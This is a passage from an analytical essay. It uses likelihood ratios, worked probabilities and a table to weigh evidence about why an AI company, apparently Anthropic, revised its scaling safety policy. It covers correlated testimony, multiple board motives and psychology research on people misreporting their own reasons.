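A tester then tells a reporter that the company rushed its safety tests. The outsider thinks there was an 80% chance of hearing this if the motive was mainly competition and a 50% chance if it was mainly learning, since a company can be in a hurry and still change a rule for good reasons. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, so the odds that the motive was mainly competition rise from 1 to 1.6, a probability of about 62%.

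Seven of the tester's colleagues say the same thing. If the outsider treats the eight accounts as independent, the combined ratio is 1.6 to the eighth power, or about 43. The outsider would then be about 98% sure of the company's motive, even though none of the eight people took part in the decision.

This reasoning is mistaken because all eight accounts describe the same schedule. Suppose the chance of a short schedule was 80% under the competition explanation and 50% under the learning explanation. Once the schedule was short, every tester would notice, and they would be equally likely to complain whatever the reason for the new policy. The eight complaints together are therefore 1.6 times as likely under the competition explanation. Starting from even odds, that gives the competition explanation a probability of 62%. The other seven accounts make it almost certain that the company rushed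 the tests, which is useful if the company denies it, but they add nothing about why it rewrote the policy.

A shared outlook has a similar effect. If all eight joined the safety team because they worried about reckless companies, they will tend to blame the short week on the same cause. They may also have discussed it with each other or read the first account in the newspaper. Fairfield and Charman suggest treating similar stories from similar informants as a single piece of evidence, and judging each new account in light of earlier ones.

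In practice, colleagues' accounts are rarely identical. Each of the other seven might have heard a different manager mention a rival's launch. If each such remark had a ratio of 1.05, the combined ratio for all eight accounts would be about 2.25 and the probability about 69%, still much nearer to 62% than to 98%. One account from a different part of the company, such as finance or policy, could easily add more evidence than all seven.

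Next, an executive says on the record that competition drove the change. If the chance of that statement is 50% when competition was the main motive and 10% when learning was, the ratio is 5. Multiplying it by the testers' 1.6 gives odds of 8 to 1 for competition, or a probability of about 89%. But the statement may also be an excuse, since blaming rivals is easier than admitting that a rule was badly designed. If that raises the 10% to 25%, the ratio falls to 2 and the probability to about 76%.

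The result also depends on where the outsider began. Fairfield and Charman recommend trying several starting points, or publishing only the ratios so that readers can supply their own:

| Evidence | Combined ratio | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight accounts of one schedule | 1.6 | 29% | 62% | 86% |
| The same eight, wrongly treated as independent | 43 | 91% | 98% | 99% |
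| One schedule, plus an admission with a ratio of 5 | 8 | 67% | 89% | 97% |
| One schedule, plus an admission with a ratio of 2 | 3.2 | 44% | 76% | 93% |

Someone who initially doubted that competition explained the policy changes would still doubt it after hearing from the testers and an executive with a ready excuse. If that person treated the testers' accounts as independent, their confidence in the competition explanation would rise to 91%.

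Evidence for the learning explanation changes the odds in the same way. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's old rules had led it to focus its security work on stopping thieves from copying its models, and that it may have neglected duller, more general improvements. He accepted some responsibility because he had stressed theft himself. Someone who only wanted permission to keep up with rivals would be less likely to criticize his own advice so specifically. If the lead drafter at the invented company wrote something similar, and it was twice as likely under the learning explanation, the odds would fall from 3.2 back to 1.6.

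A third explanation changes the calculation more. AI Safety Newsletter's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* described Anthropic's change as part of a trend of companies weakening their safety commitments as profit incentives grow. The two trends could coincide for other reasons, but revenue is a plausible main motive that the even split left out. The outsider now has to start again, giving each of the three explanations a probability of one third. Suppose the chance that an executive would blame competition is 50% if that was the main motive, 10% if learning was, and 40% if revenue was. Once an executive blames competition, the probabilities of the three explanations become 50%, 10% and 40%, respectively. The statement makes the learning explanation much less likely, but it hardly helps the outsider tell fear of a reckless rival from fear of lost sales.

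### A company with several motives

The calculation treats the company as a single decision-maker. Suppose five directors vote unanimously for a new policy that needs only three votes. Two vote for it because rivals are close behind, two because the old rule was unworkable, and one because a pause would ruin the year's sales. If any one of these motives were removed, the policy would still pass with at least three votes. So by the usual test, whether the company would have made the change without a given motive, none of the three was necessary, even though the policy would have received no votes if all three had been absent.

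Accounts of Anthropic's decision also varied somewhat. Anthropic opened its announcement by saying that it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings, while Kaplan talked to Time about competitors. The accounts that cited competition also differed. The policy describes pausing as a collective action problem, but Karnofsky did not see the race as a coordination problem, because he thought some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity.

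According to Karnofsky, staff had also disagreed about what the old policy required. Some believed its security standard required protection against model theft even by skilled employees with authorized access, while others thought the standard was lower. The two groups could easily have had different reasons for wanting to replace the policy.

A drafter's reasons mostly explain what the new text contains, while a director's reasons explain why it passed. Karnofsky's reasons account well for the separation of Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations to the industry, but outsiders know almost nothing about the directors' reasons. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* attributed a remark about not "tying [ourselves] to the mast" to a board member. Karnofsky used nearly the same image in his post, so the phrase may be his. Even if a director did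 write it, it shows a dislike of rigid promises but doesn't explain what made this one objectionable in February 2026.

### Mistakes about one's own reasons

Executives can also be wrong about their own motives. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson describe asking 52 passersby to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings that were in fact identical. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when asked about it directly.

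People can also credit an influence that had no effect. In another of the studies, students read a scene from a novel, some of them without a passage about a baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to how moving they found the scene, but 86% of those who had read it said it had made the scene more powerful. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behavior by choosing a plausible cause rather than by observing their own thinking. Psychologists call this confabulation when people do it without intending to deceive, and *Stranger than Fiction* applies the term to the shoppers' answers.

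Competition is a highly plausible cause of almost anything an AI company does, so executives might sincerely cite it even when it wasn't their motive. Such mistakes would lower the likelihood ratio of their statement just as deliberate excuses would. In the invented company example, the ratio would fall from 5 to 2 if honest mistakes raised the 10% to 25%.

Later researchers have challenged this pessimism. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had participants make 100 choices between homes to rent or movies to watch, each described by nine features. Participants then reported how much each feature had mattered to them, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained their choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 in the study of movies,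 where participants had to watch the trailer of a movie they had chosen. Participants were more accurate than decision scientists had predicted. They were also more accurate than observers who had seen every choice and were paid for correct answers, which suggests that they knew something about their decisions that observers could not learn by watching.

By that standard, Karnofsky's account of why he wanted the change deserves more weight than an outsider's guess based on dates, as long as he had no greater reason to mislead. But it was easier for participants in the experiment to know their own reasons than it is for people in a boardroom. Participants could see the features in front of them, and they reported on their choices soon after making them, with no reputation or shares at stake. They were also less accurate about the method they had used, such as whether they had relied only on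 the most important feature, than about how much each feature mattered.

Philosophers have also questioned what the stocking study showed. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) contends that skeptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. The shoppers may have known that they were comparing softness or color without knowing that position was affecting the comparison. A director could accurately describe the arguments the board discussed without knowing why one of them was so persuasive.

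The distinction matters most for money, which Anthropic does not mention in its published reasons. If a reporter asked the directors whether the value of the company's shares had influenced them, they might sincerely say no, as the shoppers did about position. They would probably say no whether or not the shares had influenced them, so the denial would be almost no evidence either way.
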